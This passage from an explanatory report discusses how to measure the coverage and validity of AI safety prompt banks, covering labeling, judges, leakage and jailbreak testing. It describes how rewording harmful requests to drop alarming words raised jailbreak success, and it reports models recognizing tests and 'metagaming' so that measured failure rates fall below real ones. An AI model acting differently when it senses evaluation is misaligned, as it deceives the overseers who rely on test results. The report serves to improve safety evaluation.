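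Every estimate in this section treats the findings or prompts as random draws from some source, but a bank filled by quota is not a random sample of anything outside its own specification. If a publisher writes 20 prompts for each of 300 listed kinds and the system fails on all of them, no kind appears only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is then zero, however many kinds the list omits. That estimate is correct only for further prompts written to the same specification, which would reveal no new kinds.

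A random sample of real conversations would be a better basis for the estimate, because the missing mass would then refer to what users do. Existing banks are a poor substitute. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from ordinary chatbot users and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the users' queries. Real attackers' prompts might be closer to the benchmarks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of such prompts to use for comparison.

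The estimate also depends heavily on how testers process their findings. The table shows what happens to the invented 7,000.

| What the testers do | Findings | Kinds seen once | Estimated missing mass |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leave the findings as they are | 7,000 | 70 | 1% |
| Keep one finding of each kind | 300 | 300 | 100% |
| Add a successful variant of every finding | 14,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Merge the kinds into 12 broad categories | 7,000 | 0 | 0% |

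None of these steps changes what the testers know about the system. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes the same extremes in estimates of how many different answers a model can give. The estimate equals the number already seen if no answer appears exactly once, and it is undefined if every answer is different. To get a meaningful figure, testers should count seeds instead of variants, keep independent findings of the same kind, and define the kinds before looking at the counts.

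Those definitions can largely determine the result even when the testers are careful. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) sorted reasoning failures from 12 models and found that the same category was the most frequent in every model. It concludes that this mostly reflects the classifier, not the models. Testers who report a missing mass should therefore include the list of kinds and the sorting rules, and ideally a second estimate from someone who sorted the findings independently.

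Attackers are the hardest problem because they look for whatever defenders have missed. A missing mass of 1% means that one finding in 100 from the same source would be new, but an attacker's chance of finding something new may be higher. If 10% of attackers sought out untested kinds of attack and succeeded, while the rest behaved like the original source, about 11% of successful attacks would be of a kind missing from the bank.

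## Whether the prompts test what their labels say

C(k) and the missing-mass estimate are both calculated from the prompts' labels, whether or not those labels are correct. A fraud cell counts as full once it holds enough prompts labeled "fraud". If half of those prompts are harmless requests, or if systems refuse the prompts only because they contain an alarming word, results from the full cell show little about how a system handles fraud.

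Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity. They need the term because they try to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores are evidence about what it is supposed to measure. Nobody can observe safety directly either, so a publisher has to show that a prompt's label is right and that a failure on the prompt means what readers will take it to mean.

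### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked at how often the makers of language model benchmarks do this. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 2,189, and a language model screened out off-topic papers, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

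| Practice | Share of the 445 |
|---|---:|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| Reuses material from earlier benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Makes a comparison with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Reports uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% |

A definition is of little use if other researchers would reject it. Bean and colleagues judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks have a widely accepted one. They give "harmlessness" as one example of a contested idea.

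Most of these benchmarks test ability. Only about 36 (8.1%) concern alignment, or whether models behave as people intend. The review also leaves out banks that companies release without peer review. Yu and colleagues' review of 210 safety benchmarks is more relevant here and found a similar problem. Only 79 (38%) tie their definitions or measures to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard.

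### Relabeling prompts blind

The most direct check is to have experts in the field label the prompts without seeing the original labels, then compare the two sets. The publisher draws a random sample from each cell and gives it to the experts, along with the list of categories, their definitions and a "none of these" option. Each expert works alone. Hiding the labels matters because a reviewer who sees "fraud" above a borderline prompt will be inclined to accept that label.

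Reviewers will sometimes agree by luck, so publishers usually report a statistic called kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected from chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two experts each check the same 200 prompts from a fraud category, a kappa of 1 means they agree perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than chance would produce. But there are several ways to calculate chance agreement, and they can give very different results.

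| | Second expert: fraud | Second expert: not fraud |
|---|---:|---:|
| First expert: fraud | 165 | 15 |
| First expert: not fraud | 15 | 5 |

The two experts agree on 170 of the 200 prompts, or 85%. Each accepted 90% of the prompts, and two people who accepted 90% at random would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for that chance agreement, is only 0.17. The Brennan–Prediger version assumes that guessers would choose each option equally often, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70. The low figure reflects real disagreement about which prompts to reject, since at least one expert rejected 35 but both rejected only five. A publisher should name the version it used and print the table of the two experts' decisions. A cautious coverage count would include only the 165 prompts that both experts accepted.

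Bean and colleagues used the Brennan–Prediger version of kappa to check their own review. The average was 0.524 on the 46 papers they coded twice, which would mean 76% agreement on a question with two options or 64% on a question with four. The percentages in their review are therefore approximate, even though experts did the coding and published papers are probably easier to classify than deliberately misleading prompts.

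Experts can also agree on a label that is too broad to be useful. Yu and colleagues cite research in which prompts labeled "violent wrongdoing" fell into separate groups, such as planning an attack and playing a part in a story. Both groups fit the label, but a cell full of story prompts doesn't test whether a system will help plan an attack. Reviewers could catch this by writing one sentence about the harm that would follow if the system complied.

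### Would anyone send this?

A correctly labeled prompt can still be one that no user would write. Publishers check for this by asking people to rate how realistic each prompt is, but the ratings are hard to interpret without a baseline. Publishers can get one by mixing in real prompts without telling the raters. An average of 3.1 out of 5 for the bank is good if the real prompts average 3.2, but poor if they average 4.4.

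The raters also need to know what kind of user each prompt is supposed to come from. A frightened teenager, a careless swindler and a professional criminal would write very differently, so a prompt that is realistic for one may be implausible for another.

Companies with enough users can start from real conversations instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, gives results on "Production Benchmarks", which represent difficult examples from real use. Each conversation may be realistic, but the mix is not, because OpenAI built the benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

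### Refusing the words or the harm

In February 2026, Golchin and Wetter reported that AdvBench and HarmBench contain near-duplicates and rely heavily on openly alarming words. When they counted the most common words and phrases in the two sets, many were of this kind, such as "steal confidential information" and "without getting caught". They argue that real attackers rarely write this way because it triggers a model's safeguards.

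Making the wording less overt raised the average failure rate across ten models from about 4% to 88% on AdvBench and from 11% to 79% on HarmBench. The models, all now older, were Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Grok 4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 7B, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2. Golchin and Wetter conclude that refusals depend largely on alarming words, so these datasets make models look safer than they are.

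Rewording a request may change what it asks for, and if the reworded prompt is no longer harmful, a helpful response to it is not a failure. GPT-5.1 both reworded the prompts and judged the responses, so it could have misread a request the same way both times. As precautions, Golchin and Wetter gave the judge a statement of the original harm, told it to rate a response as safer if the request had drifted from the original, and compared its verdicts with people's.

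The objection probably can't explain the whole rise. Suppose half of the reworded AdvBench requests had lost their harm, and the judge wrongly counted every response to them as a failure. About 75% of the responses to the other half would still have been failures. For the failure rate on the requests that kept their harm to fall back to 4%, about 87% of the rewordings would have to have lost theirs. Blind reviewers could settle this by reading each pair and deciding whether both versions ask for the same thing.

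It is less clear what the rise shows about the original prompts. Golchin and Wetter also use their rewording as an attack, so the result may show mainly that the models were vulnerable to one more attack tactic. Some people do ask for harmful things outright, and AdvBench is a reasonable test of whether a system refuses such requests, as long as nobody treats the score as evidence of how the system responds to people who word their requests more carefully.

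A prompt bank also needs harmless twins to test whether a system reacts to words or to harm. These prompts use the same alarming words as harmful ones but for a legitimate purpose, such as asking how to kill a frozen computer program. The table shows the refusal rates of two hypothetical systems.

| Request | Wording | First system refuses | Second system refuses |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful | Alarming | 96% | 96% |
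| Harmful | Plain | 35% | 91% |
| Harmless | Alarming | 62% | 6% |
| Harmless | Plain | 2% | 2% |

The two systems would score as equally safe on a bank made up only of harmful requests in alarming words. The other rows show that the first system mostly reacts to vocabulary, so it would help a criminal who words a request carefully and refuse a system administrator whose harmless request contains alarming words.

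### What model rankings say about the labels

A publisher can also test its labels without reading any prompts. If two banks both measure bias, they should rank the same models in roughly the same order. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and grouped the benchmarks by what they claim to measure. They then calculated how closely each pair of rankings matched, on a scale from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order).

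Benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning agreed fairly well with each other, but safety benchmarks with the same label often didn't. Among those labeled as tests of refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content, many pairs had correlations that were near zero or negative. A developer's model could therefore score well on one bias benchmark and badly on another without either result being a mistake.

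Some benchmarks may also measure the wrong thing. When Desai and colleagues ranked models by their accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias test, the rankings matched those from reasoning benchmarks better than those from other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. This matters for coverage because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases.

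The format of a test had a similar effect. A multiple-choice test of refusal produced model rankings closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of free-response refusal tests. A publisher that converts its prompts to multiple choice to save money may change what they measure.

Desai and colleagues don't treat weak agreement as proof that a benchmark is bad, since "bias" may cover several unrelated things. That seems fair, but it doesn't help a publisher whose coverage table has a single row for bias. If that row combines things that vary independently, the publisher should split it into several.

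The study also provides some evidence for including harmless twins. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to answer fewer harmless ones, so a refusal score partly measures general caution. But OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both counts compared with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

### Weighting failures by how often people ask

Even with valid prompts, a failure rate of 5% on hate speech and 5% on self-harm would not mean equal exposure for users, because people ask about the two at different rates. Yu and colleagues propose adjusting for this:

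calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The prevalence is how often such requests occur in real use. The result estimates the share of all requests a system receives that are both of that kind and not refused. Yu and colleagues illustrate the formula with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, on the AIR 2024 categories and with prevalences from the WildChat conversations.

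Two of the four results they print don't follow from the formula. For violence, (1 − 0.806) × 0.0079 is about 0.0015, but they print 0.0115. For sexual content, (1 − 0.848) × 0.0593 is about 0.0090, but they print 0.0012.

| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Printed result | Recalculated result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
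| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

The errors reverse the order of the two largest categories. Violence is almost ten times as frequent as sexual content in the printed table, but sexual content is about six times as frequent as violence in the corrected one. Yu and colleagues' main point still holds, because categories with fairly similar refusal rates differ greatly in exposure. In every million requests, the model would fail to refuse about 9,000 for sexual content and 11 about self-harm.

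The formula assumes that real requests are about as hard to handle as the benchmark's, which is doubtful. Much of the sexual content in WildChat may be fiction that a provider permits, while a benchmark contains requests that break a rule. The formula also does not account for severity. For the two categories to count equally, a self-harm failure would have to be about 800 times as bad as a sexual-content failure, which some people would say it is.

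The weighted figure can also reflect a product's popularity more than its safety. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 gave inadequate responses equally often (12.5%) in scenarios about suicide attempts. When they weighted the results by the number of users and the severity of the failures, the estimated burden was about 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The weighted estimate can help a regulator decide where to look first, but the unweighted rate is more useful to a school choosing between the two products.

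### Prompts that leak into training

A bank can pass all of these checks when it is released and still lose its validity later. The first cause is leakage, when test prompts end up in the training data of new models. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes the usual routes. Web crawlers collect the benchmark's files and the blog posts and teaching materials that discuss them, and developers add similar questions to their training sets, sometimes on purpose. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) adds that people copy new benchmarks into other datasets so quickly that even restricted benchmarks can enter training data indirectly. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that deleting exact copies from the training data isn't enough, because paraphrases and discussions of the same questions remain.

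The clearest recent evidence comes from tests of ability. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) examined four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing past its answer. They counted a test item as leaked only if the model produced the complete question and its reference answer word for word when neither was in the input.

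Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, including a spelling mistake in one of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. The new score is deliberately harsh, since the model might have solved some of those problems anyway. However, the method misses items that a model has learned from but doesn't recite.

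Leaving part of a test out of the instructions may not keep it hidden from models either. The same paper repeated an earlier study of whether models, while solving tasks, mention grading rules they were never given. Kimi K3.1 Pro did so on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. In one example, it listed the vocal ranges that a hidden test required for a four-part harmony. The model could have guessed those ranges, which are standard in music textbooks, but guessing is a less likely explanation for the difference between the two models.

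Training on leaked safety prompts alone may not help a model much, because most of them, unlike programming problems, have no answer to memorize beyond a refusal. The bigger risk, as with China's question banks, is that a developer trains a model to refuse those particular prompts. A good score would then show little about how the model handles other requests in the same cell.

### Models that recognize a test

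A model might also behave better because it detects that it is being tested. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often detected this. OpenAI looks for a broader habit it calls metagaming, in which a model's written reasoning addresses how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as relayed by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra had two months earlier. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews such reports closely, expects later versions to be aware in every test unless OpenAI changes course. One comparison is too little to support that prediction, but the increase is bad for anyone who relies on stored prompts.

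The trade publication Forkast reported that the evaluator Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioning that it was in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop is not necessarily an improvement, because the newer model may have noticed tests without mentioning them. In a separate account, OpenAI warns that metagaming may not stay visible in a model's reasoning.

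To see how much this could matter, suppose a system behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test and normally otherwise. If it recognizes a share s of the tests, then

measured failure rate = (1 − s) × failure rate in real use

If a system fails on 2% of real requests but recognizes 80% of the tests and passes all of those, its measured failure rate would be 0.4%. This is close to a worst case, because recognizing a test need not change a model's behavior. Most of the evidence also comes from alignment tests, which examine what a model does on its own, and may not apply to ordinary harmful requests. But a famous prompt from a public bank must be among the easiest tests to recognize, which is another reason to care about realism.

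### Full marks and new attacks

Old prompts also become too easy. OpenAI introduced its Production Benchmarks because models were scoring near the maximum on the earlier set, and it has dropped two older tests of prompt injection for the same reason. GPT-6 Astra now scores 99.99% on OpenAI's test of whether users can override higher-priority instructions. At failure rates that low, a run of 1,000 prompts will usually find no failures, so it can't show whether the next model is better. The old prompts are still worth running because a sudden failure would show that something had broken.

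Replacing easy prompts with ones that current models fail creates its own bias. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts comes from attacker models that OpenAI told to break earlier GPT models. As OpenAI points out, those earlier models naturally do badly on it, so part of GPT-6 Astra's lead over them comes from how the set was made.

Attackers change their methods when one stops working, but a stored prompt stays the same. OpenAI therefore also uses attackers that read each response and adjust. The model passes only if it withstands every attempt within a fixed budget. A model that withstands 99% of single attempts may still fail this test, even though it would score 99% on a stored bank where each prompt is sent once.

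### Keeping a bank useful

Hidden sets, like the one AILuminate uses for grading, are the standard defense against leakage. As with MLCommons' secret jailbreak attacks, outsiders can't check the labels, which makes blind relabeling by an independent reviewer more important. Hidden sets also become less secret with use. Testing a model that runs on its developer's servers means sending the prompts to that developer, so the set may not stay hidden from the company with the most to gain from seeing it. OpenAI also hides the source of some attacks. Half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests come from an attacker model that it never used to produce training data. This is a better test of whether the training generalizes, although OpenAI controls both that attacker and the one used for training.

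Bean and colleagues recommend an easier measure for public files, a canary string. This unique marker lets developers find the file in their training data and remove it. It takes almost no effort to add, but developers have to look for it, and it fails when someone copies the prompts without the marker.

Rotation limits the damage by replacing some prompts on a schedule. At the roughly $7 that Hui and colleagues spent on each expert-checked prompt, replacing a quarter of a 12,000-prompt bank every three months would cost about $84,000 a year. Rotation can also make scores harder to compare over time, since the new prompts may be more difficult than the old ones. A publisher can check for this by running both sets on the same unchanged model before retiring the old prompts.

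Dated versions of a test let a buyer check whether its material is newer than a model's training data. OpenAI built a version of a hacking test called ExploitBench from software vulnerabilities of the previous three months, June to August 2026, because older ones might have been in its model's training data. But three months may not supply enough material to fill the rarer cells, and the version stops being fresh once developers train on data from that summer.

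Fresh variants are the quickest remedy. MaxxBench, for example, changes the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 75.8% on the original tasks and 62.5% on the changed ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops suggest that the models had overfitted to the originals, but the changed tasks could also be harder. Testing a model that predates the original tasks on both versions would help to separate the two explanations, because it could not have overfitted to them. In a safety bank, each variant's label also needs to be checked again, for the same reason that people question Golchin and Wetter's rewordings.

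## Why two coverage figures can rarely be compared

Coverage figures for two banks can be impossible to compare even when both banks have valid prompts and correct labels. If one publisher reports 60% and another 80%, they have probably used different lists of harms and tactics, counted different units or run their tests differently, and they may not mean the same thing by "coverage".

### Coverage of inputs and of outcomes

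C(k) measures input coverage, the share of listed cells that hold enough prompts. Outcome coverage is the share of cells in which a tester found failures. In the invented bank of 12 cells, seven hold at least ten prompts, so input coverage is 58%. If a system fails in four of those seven and nowhere else, outcome coverage is 33%. The other eight cells include three where the tester found no failures with at least ten prompts and five that had fewer than ten, but a reader who sees only the 33% can't tell these two groups apart.

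*Jailbreak-Zero* gives a formula for outcome coverage. For P hazard categories and L languages,

coverage = (1 / (P × L)) × Σ [x > N]

where x is the number of distinct working attack prompts that the tester finds for one category in one language within a fixed budget. The bracket is 1 if x exceeds the threshold N and 0 otherwise. With a budget of 10,000 prompts, N is 1,000, so a category counts as covered if more than 10% of the prompts work. A category with 900 working attacks counts as uncovered, and a developer who took "uncovered" to mean "safe" would be badly mistaken.

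A higher value can come from either a better attack or a less safe model, as the paper notes. Its English-language results, on 14 categories, include examples of both.

| Model under attack | Attacking model | Categories covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B, as released | 9 of 14 | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B, trained on earlier attacks | 13 of 14 | 92.9% |
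| Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 27B, as released | 11 of 14 | 78.6% |

Llama did better than Mistral when both faced the same attacker, but someone who saw only the last two rows might conclude that Llama is less safe. The trained attacker covered four more categories than the original but found slightly fewer topics per category (182 on average, compared with 196), so higher outcome coverage doesn't guarantee more variety within a category.

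Publishers can also assign the same failure to different cells. AILuminate counts an unsafe response under the prompt's category, even if the harm belongs to another category. Ghosh and colleagues describe a defamation prompt whose response contains no defamation but helps with a nonviolent crime. AILuminate would record a defamation failure. *Jailbreak-Zero* would not count the prompt as a success, because its rule requires the response to violate the policy that the prompt targets.

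### AILuminate's several totals

Even input counts can differ for a single, well-documented benchmark. These figures all describe AILuminate or its predecessor:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---:|---|
| 1,200 | Prompts that anyone can download under an open license |
| 12,000 | The practice set, or the official set, in one language |
| 24,000 | Both sets in one language |
| 43,090 | Prompts in v0.5, the 2024 predecessor |
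| 59,624 | Prompts in the whole family of benchmarks |

MLCommons' *Technical Users* web page describes the 12,000 practice prompts as "public". According to Ghosh and colleagues, only a tenth of them are openly available. "Public" probably just distinguishes the practice set from the secret one, but a reader could conclude that half of the 24,000 prompts are free to download, when the true share is 5%.

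The same page describes the 1,200 open prompts as a sample of the official test, but the paper and MLCommons' announcement of the open prompts both say they come from the practice set. The page's wording is therefore probably loose. Taken literally, it would mean MLCommons had published a tenth of its secret set. The page also lists four versions of the test, with 1,200, 12,000, 12,000 and 12,000 prompts. These add up to 37,200, although there are only about 24,000 prompts per language.

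The 59,624 figure comes from MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, as the page stood in May 2026. It covers safety tests in English, French and Chinese, plus the jailbreak tests, but isn't broken down. Three languages at 24,000 prompts each would make 72,000, so the total must leave something out. Two full languages would leave 11,624 prompts for everything else. The Chinese set may have been incomplete, since in June MLCommons listed Chinese both as part of the family and as still in development. A one-line breakdown by language and test would show what the total includes.

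A published total may also come from an older version of the bank. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the technology company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) credit AILuminate v1.0 and v1.1 with over 43,000 prompts. That figure probably comes from v0.5, since *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* gives a total of 43,090. Version 0.5 had prompts for seven of the 13 hazards on its own list (54%), while v1.0 has prompts for all 12 on its list. Coverage of the bank's own list thus rose to 100%, even though v1.0 has 44% fewer prompts.

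None of this suggests that MLCommons meant to mislead anyone. Totals vary when different people describe different parts of a project. Other publishers also have to choose which units to count. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), for example, presents a Chinese safety benchmark and reports 538 base queries and 8,877 transformed ones.

### Differences in how testers run the prompts

Even if two publishers use the same list and the same unit, their failure rates, and therefore their outcome coverage, depend on how they run the test.

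Some tests send single prompts, and others hold conversations in which the attacker responds to refusals. Conley and Chang did both with 15 proprietary models, using 2,006 single prompts per model and 6,986 conversational attacks in total. GPT-5.4 failed on 2.7% of the single prompts and Nova 2 Lite on 34.1%. In conversations, GPT-5.4 failed 24.7% of the time and Nova 2 Lite 7.9%. The two tests may have differed in content as well as in the number of turns, so conversation alone may not explain the reversal. These models are also no longer current. Still, a buyer who relied on the single-prompt results would have ranked these two models in the wrong order for conversations.

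The conversational rates also depend on the unit counted. They are shares of attacks, and there were about 4.8 attacks per conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 11.2% of attacks. If a conversation counted as a failure whenever any of its attacks worked, the same results could give a rate from about 11% to 54%, depending on how the failures were spread across conversations.

Testers also differ in how many times they try and how many of those tries must succeed. *Jailbreak-Zero* uses two nearly opposite rules. On HarmBench, a request counts as a success if any of 30 attack prompts works. In the tests by hazard category, a prompt counts as a success only if the judge finds all five sampled responses unsafe. A prompt that draws an unsafe response half the time would pass the all-five rule about 3% of the time, but about 97% of the time if one unsafe response in five were enough.

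The overall success rate under one counting rule isn't enough to calculate the rate under another. For example, one system might always comply with 20 of 100 requests and refuse the rest, while another complies with each of the 100 requests one time in five. Both have a success rate of 20% with one try. If a request counts as a success when any of 49 tries succeeds, the first system stays at 20% and the second reaches nearly 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a smaller effect of this kind in two older Llama models. Across most settings, the rate for a single response stayed near 20%, but the rate for at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings made responses more random.

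The system under test may be a bare model or a full product with filters. According to the OECD's catalog entry *AILuminate benchmark v1.0*, testers can apply the benchmark to either. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that their published results mix different types of system, because developers can add safeguards to models that testers reach through an online service. A single setting can also change results substantially. Conley and Chang found that turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut its failure rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%.

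### When the judges differ

A judge's mistakes can change outcome coverage even when the system under test makes none. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of acceptable responses and each cell has 200 prompts, a perfectly safe system has a 98% chance of at least one false failure in a given cell. A publisher that counts a cell as covered after a single failure would then report nearly 100% outcome coverage. A threshold such as the 10% in *Jailbreak-Zero* largely prevents this if false alarms are much rarer than that.

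Failure rates can be corrected if the publisher knows the judge's error rates. Solving the earlier formula for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

where TPR is again the share of real failures caught and FPR the share of acceptable responses wrongly flagged. In this invented example, the correction reverses the order of two results.

| | First publisher | Second publisher |
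|---|---:|---:|
| Reported failure rate | 30% | 20% |
| TPR | 90% | 70% |
| FPR | 20% | 2% |
| Corrected failure rate | 14% | 26% |

The error rates have to come from responses like the ones in the test, so the labeled sample for MLCommons' jailbreak judge can't be used to correct that benchmark's results.

*Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compared several judges on the same task and found that they missed very different shares of harmful responses. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 responses that four open models gave under five attack methods. Another judge had flagged all of these responses as harmful, but people agreed about only 1,437, or 22%. (The paper gives the harmful share as 78%, but its counts show that the two percentages are swapped.) In one comparison, an attack that makes up to 10,000 tries per request appeared to be the most successful, but it came last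 once the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of flagged responses that were really harmful.

The coin flip in the title refers to the performance of four other judges, which did only slightly better than chance on a sample split equally between harmful and harmless responses. That sample was unusually hard because the first step had removed most plain refusals, which almost any judge gets right. There is also no way to tell from the study how many harmful responses the first judge missed, so the study's correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back the missed responses.

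One of the paper's remedies would reduce coverage by dropping requests that are hard to judge reliably. Keeping only the 41 most reliably judged requests out of 100 raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%. A publisher that did the same would have a more trustworthy failure rate but might leave some cells empty. These would most likely be the cells for subtle harms such as propaganda, which the researchers suggest are harder to judge than explicit violence. Labeling those responses by hand would cost more but keep the cells filled.

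### Identical results, different averages

Even with the same judge and the same number of tries, an overall failure rate depends on the mix of prompts. If a system is tested on two banks of 1,000 prompts each, and its failure rate for each tactic is the same in both, its overall failure rate can still be higher on one bank because that bank has more prompts using the tactics it fails on most often.

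| Tactic | Failure rate in both banks | First bank: prompts | First bank: failures | Second bank: prompts | Second bank: failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain request | 2% | 700 | 14 | 100 | 2 |
| Encoding | 10% | 200 | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| Role-play | 40% | 100 | 40 | 700 | 280 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 74 (7.4%) | 1,000 | 302 (30.2%) |

The overall failure rate is four times as high on the second bank only because that bank has more role-play. The mix of tactics can even make a safer system look worse. A system that fails half as often on every tactic would have a failure rate of 15.1% on the second bank, about twice the first system's rate on the first bank.

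Reweighting removes the effect by applying one mix to both sets of results:

reweighted rate = Σ (tactic's share of the common mix × failure rate on that tactic)

With equal shares, both banks give (2% + 10% + 40%) / 3, or 17.3%. With a mix of 80% plain requests, 15% encoding and 5% role-play, both give 5.1%. Because the figure depends on the mix, a publisher should state the mix used. It should also print the rate for each tactic so that others can apply their own mix.

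Reweighting can't supply a rate for a tactic that one bank lacks. It also gives small groups more weight. The first bank's 40% for role-play comes from only 100 prompts and has a margin of error of almost 10 percentage points, but it counts for a third of the equally weighted result. Reweighting also corrects only for differences in the labels it uses. If the role-play prompts are about insults in one bank and weapons in the other, the publisher would need to reweight by hazard as well.

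Published averages differ in this way. Conley and Chang divide all successes by all attempts, so groups with more prompts count for more, while the average success rate in *Jailbreak-Zero* gives every hazard category equal weight. Conley and Chang also deliberately chose difficult prompts for some sensitive subjects, and warn that the resulting rates do not estimate real-world frequency. Comparisons between tactics within one bank can have the same problem. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, applying all 21 attack methods to all 538 queries would give 11,298 prompts, but the benchmark has 8,877. Unless the same queries are missing for every method, some methods were tested on a different mix of queries from others.

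### Mapping two banks onto one list

Comparing the coverage of two banks requires sorting the prompts in both into the same cells. Matching categories by name may not be enough. The 14 categories in *Jailbreak-Zero* come from Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, and 12 of them have nearly the same names as AILuminate's 12. Of the other two, AILuminate includes elections under specialized advice and has no counterpart for abuse of code interpreters.

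Even this small difference changes the coverage figure. Llama 3.1 8B had nine of the 14 categories covered, or 64%. If a tester merged elections into specialized advice and dropped code interpreters, the figure could be from seven to nine of 12 (58% to 75%), depending on which nine categories were covered originally.

Matching names can also hide different definitions. AILuminate treats medical advice without a disclaimer as a violation, and its reviewers don't consider whether the advice is correct. Another bank might use the same label for prompts that test whether medical advice is accurate. A more reliable comparison works from the prompts:

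1. Choose a common list with written definitions, preferably one that neither publisher wrote.
2. Mix the seeds from both banks and have at least two people relabel them blind.
3. Measure how often the reviewers agree, separately for each bank.
4. Count the seeds that fit nowhere on the list, and publish examples.
5. Apply the same minimum per cell to both banks.

Reviewers can sort a random sample of a large bank, but the sample may miss cells that hold only a few seeds. The table shows an invented result for a list of 20 cells.

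| | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---:|---:|
| Seeds | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Seeds that fit nowhere on the list | 1,500 (15%) | 200 (5%) |
| Cells with at least ten seeds | 14 (70%) | 12 (60%) |
| Cells that only this bank fills | 5 | 3 |

Both banks fill nine of the 20 cells, and failure rates can be compared only in those nine. The coverage percentages should still use all 20 cells, because a buyer wants to know which cells only one bank fills. The first bank has higher coverage but can't replace the second, which fills three cells that the first does not. Three other cells have too few prompts in both banks.

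The 1,500 unmapped seeds could be poor prompts or could test harms that the common list omits. If they were about one subject, such as election fraud, the list would need another entry and both percentages would change.

Disagreement between reviewers limits how finely the banks can be compared. The tester can calculate coverage once with each reviewer's labels. If the first bank fills 14 cells according to one reviewer and 11 according to the other, a two-cell lead over the second bank is weak evidence that the first covers more.

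### One bank for every system

Most buyers want to choose between systems, which they can do without the mapping. They can run the same bank on every system, with the same number of tries, judge and rule for success. The bank may still have gaps and an odd mix of prompts, but they are the same for every system. Buyers choosing a finished product should test it with its usual safeguards, while developers choosing a model to build on should test the models without them.

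Every AILuminate grade except "Excellent" depends on the ratio of a system's violation rate to that of a reference. To set the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring systems among fairly open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the higher of their violation rates. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good", and one from 1.5 up to 3 earns "Fair". Ghosh and colleagues argue that using a reference substantially reduces the effect of the judge's bias on grades, because the bias affects the reference too.

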